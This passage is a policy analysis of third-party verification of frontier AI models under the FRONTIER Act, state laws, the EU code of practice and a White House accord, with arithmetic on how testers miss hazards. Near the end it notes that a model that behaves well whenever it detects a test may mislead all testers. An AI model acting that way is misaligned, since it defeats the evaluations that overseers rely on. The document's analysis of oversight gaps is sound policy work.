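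#### Who pays the verifier, and what it can lose

Under the bill, the developer retains the verifier. The text contains nothing about payment, but a company that retains a firm normally pays it, and Weil objects to the bill on that basis. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, which will be difficult for an organisation that gets most of its income from AI developers. The bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

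The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan it submitted for its assessments is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- It is no longer independent of the AI industry.
- Models it verified turn out not to have adequate protection against catastrophe.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
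- It fails to carry out its duties under the Act.

A verifier can keep its licence when models it checked turn out to be unsafe, if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report bad news, but also to recommend every precaution they can think of, since a longer list protects them better. The developer may then struggle to tell which precautions matter.

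A verifier would have little to lose except its licence, because the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. And the threat of revocation may be weak if there are only a few verifiers. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms were left. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled with it, and many observers thought they did so because they were afraid of putting another firm out of business. An Under Secretary with only three licensed verifiers would have the same reason to avoid revoking a licence.

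#### Emergency orders

The government's own strongest power would be to stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. Under the draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October, by contrast, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

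The official summary, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes this power as the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If the bill had been law in June, the administration might have had to use this power, rather than export controls, to take Anthropic's models out of public use. The company would then have received a hearing and a written explanation.

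#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

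The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under Trahan's rewrite. The rewrite would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

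The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Quick progress in the next one is unlikely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion on 1 December in which none of the three speakers expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. One of them, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, criticised the bill for blocking state laws for three years. The three-year limit comes from a draft published in June, but the July text has no end date.

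Funding is also uncertain. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, partly to oversee the verifiers. The sponsors later split that draft into 11 bills, and the FRONTIER Act itself contains no funding for licensing verifiers.

### What the states have tried

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Each model's report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use them. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier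 version that would have made audits compulsory from 2030.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, which officials then verify. The law is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. This seems a reasonable first step when nobody knows which precautions work. But officials who receive only documents can verify little more than whether the documents are consistent, and the report accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

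Illinois's SB 315 largely resembles the laws in California and New York, but it goes further by requiring independent third-party audits, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as its main distinguishing feature. An auditor who can question staff and read the test logs may discover that a company never ran a test it described, which a reader of the published framework could not. The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million, while the federal proposal would allow up to $1 million per violation per day.

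Connecticut is trying out licensed verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. Under SB 5, which the governor signed this year, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five of them. Weil reports that their certificates would help a company defend itself in court without shielding it completely. Companies would therefore have a reason to submit to checks, but a court could still decide that the verifier was wrong.

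California's SB 813 would have offered a much larger reward, a shield from liability for harm, to developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Reports conflict on whether the bill became law, but Weil, who follows these bills closely, says it failed in this year's session. A strong shield would have been risky if developers could choose a lenient verifier, because victims would have lost their main way of challenging the result.

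Utah may be next, as Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reports. Legislators there are also discussing whether to make audits compulsory and how to handle conflicts of interest when companies choose their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied at the December discussion that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures. This is a fair point, because auditors can check compliance with a framework today but have no agreed standard for adequacy, so each will apply its own.

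### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

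The code calls for outside testing before release more clearly than the other texts do. Signatories run their own tests and, with two exceptions, also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with enough time, access and information to do so properly.

One exemption from outside testing covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and its developer must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests of dangerous abilities, and the two must have no known difference that would increase the risk. This spares developers from paying for a new outside test after every small update. But a change that looks minor may be the most important one, as with the Boeing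 737 MAX.

The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it can go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, the rule could keep harmless models off the market only because evaluators were busy. But qualified evaluators are scarcest for the least understood dangers, such as loss of control, so outside tests may be missing where the developer is most likely to be wrong.

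The developer first decides whether an exception applies, but must justify the decision to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model. The Office can run its own evaluation or appoint experts to do so. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), the Commission can demand source code and model weights, and fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU is therefore the only one of these jurisdictions where a public body can both retest a model and act on the result without showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

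Mills also reports that Australia is considering a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents to the government quickly. Parliament has not passed it. The evidence is weak because it comes from a short article on a little-known site that elsewhere confuses the EU's rules for general-purpose models with those for high-risk systems. Mills doesn't explain who would choose the evaluator, pay it or act on its findings, which would determine how effective the duty was.

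### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
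3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have used a similar structure for decades. Its best feature is the board committee, because a safety team overruled by the people in charge of a launch can appeal to directors who don't run the product. But those directors still have a duty to the company, and a delay could be expensive. The accord also has no equivalent of the government examiners who read bank auditors' reports and can order changes.

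The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't set out who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The companies have since agreed on dates for hiring auditors and writing minimum standards. If they keep to those dates, they will fill some of these gaps. The accord suggests that turning the four layers into law may make sense later.

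### The texts side by side

| Text | Sets the standard | Tests | Pays | Checks | Decides on release | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer, above a government minimum | Developer | Developer | Auditor, yearly | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer and verifier, above a government minimum | Developer; the verifier may add tests | Developer | Auditor, yearly; licensed verifier, at least twice a year | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Developer; the verifier is mostly immune |
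| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | State officials and the public, from documents | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Independent auditor | Developer | Developer |
| Connecticut pilot | State and approved verifier | Developer; the verifier may add tests | Developer, typically | Approved verifier | Developer | Developer, with some help in court |
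| EU code | Developer, subject to the AI Office | Developer and outside evaluator, with two exceptions | Developer | AI Office | Developer, unless the Commission restricts the model | Developer |
| White House Accord | Companies | Company | Company | Internal team and external auditor | Company, with a board committee watching | Company, under ordinary law |

In every row, the developer pays for testing and makes the first decision on release. Independent oversight in these texts mostly means a second opinion that the developer buys. Only the FRONTIER Act and the EU code let a government overrule the developer, and the FRONTIER Act does so only in emergencies.

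### Duplicated work and neglected work

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would receive at least three outside reports a year, one from its auditor and two from its verifier. Some of the work would overlap, since both have to determine whether the developer followed its framework. An Illinois audit and a European evaluation could repeat much of that work.

The expense is modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about $1 million. At that price, three reports would take 0.1% of the $3.3 billion that a developer at the bottom of the top class spends on AI each year. For a developer that barely counts as large, one audit would take 0.3% of annual AI spending. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and if the few dozen organisations that can do this work spend their time answering the same question in three formats, they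 will have less time for new questions. Governments could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's reports on routine matters and repeating the work only for the most dangerous abilities.

Gaps are a more serious fault than duplication, and some are in the laws and accords themselves. No one outside a large developer has to judge whether its framework is adequate unless the company is also very large, and SB 53 requires no outside judgement for companies of any size.

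A developer that expects a verifier to look for hazards may look less hard itself, while the verifier may assume that the developer has already covered the obvious ones. Suppose a careful tester misses 10% of hazards, but one who relies on someone else misses 30%. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, two such reliant testers together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so society would pay for two testers and get little more safety than one careful tester could provide.

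The verifier could limit this by doing some of its own tests before it reads the developer's results. Similarly, in some breast screening programmes, two specialists read each X-ray, and the second does not know what the first concluded. Independent testing takes longer than reviewing the developer's report, but it makes carelessness on either side easier to notice.

### When the results conflict

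A developer's tests will eventually suggest that a model is safe when an outsider's suggest that it isn't. Whether the launch is delayed then depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either tester can delay the launch, 4% of dangerous models get through and 19% of safe ones are delayed. If both must object, 36% of dangerous models get through and 1% of safe ones are delayed.

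Whether one tester's objection should be enough to delay a launch, or both should have to object, depends on how much harm the model could do. Suppose that one model in 50 is dangerous, and count the loss from delaying a safe model as 1. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 99, the expected loss per model is about 0.27 when either tester can delay the launch and 0.72 when both have to object. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is only 10, the expected losses are 0.19 and 0.08, so it is better to require both objections. A single objection should therefore be enough to delay a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not one that might write more convincing spam.

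Most of these texts have no rule for settling a disagreement between a developer and an outside tester. When the developer decides, it can treat any disagreement as permission to launch, so a launch is stopped only if both object. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a verifier found a developer's precautions inadequate and its reply weak, the Under Secretary would receive the verifier's report, the reply and the verifier's opinion of it. But unless regulations under the Act went further, nobody could stop the launch until the risk became both catastrophic and imminent. A short automatic delay while a third party repeated the disputed test would fill this gap without giving the verifier a permanent veto.

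### Placing the blame

Mixed arrangements can also make it hard to establish who is responsible for an accident, which is known as the problem of many hands. The developer can point out that the verifier passed the model, the verifier can say it relied on the developer's data, and the regulator can say it only set minimum requirements.

The FRONTIER Act makes clear whom a victim should sue, because it protects verifiers from most lawsuits and leaves developers exposed to them. A verifier that subcontracts part of an assessment remains fully responsible for it. Developers and verifiers must also keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, so an investigator could find out who knew what. However, a careless verifier pays nothing to the victims, who may also get nothing if the developer goes bankrupt.

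The White House Accord is much weaker here. It gives each layer a task, but no one outside the company can find out which layer failed.

### When overlap catches errors

Supporters of mixed arrangements reply that a second check is meant to duplicate some of the first. Airliners have two pilots for a similar reason, and METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found weaknesses that the company's own staff had let through. This argument depends on the testers failing for different reasons, because a second test that fails for the same reason as the first mostly adds false confidence.

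People who work separately often make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification, and ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but at least two failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than independent mistakes would explain. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

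Suppose all testers miss a share *c* of hazards because of a shared blind spot, and each independently misses a share *m* of the rest. Together, *n* testers then miss *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ of all hazards. If *c* is 5% and *m* is 20%, one tester misses 24%, two miss 8.8% and three miss 5.8%. Adding more testers with the same blind spot can never bring the figure below 5%. Two testers without the blind spot would miss only 4%, so replacing one of two similar testers with a different kind catches more hazards than adding a third similar one.

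AI testers probably share several blind spots. Many use the same public benchmarks, and some use the same few models to grade the answers. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it may mislead all of them. Testers are more likely to fail for different reasons if one tests the model's answers and another studies its internal workings, or if one keeps its questions secret from the developer. It also helps if different organisations pay them, since two firms that both hope for the developer's next contract may be lenient about the same finding.

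The EU code does fairly well by this measure when no exception applies, because the outside evaluators test the model themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends largely on the plan each verifier submits for its licence. If the auditor and the verifier work mainly from the developer's own test records, a hazard the developer never tested for will be missing from all three sets of findings.
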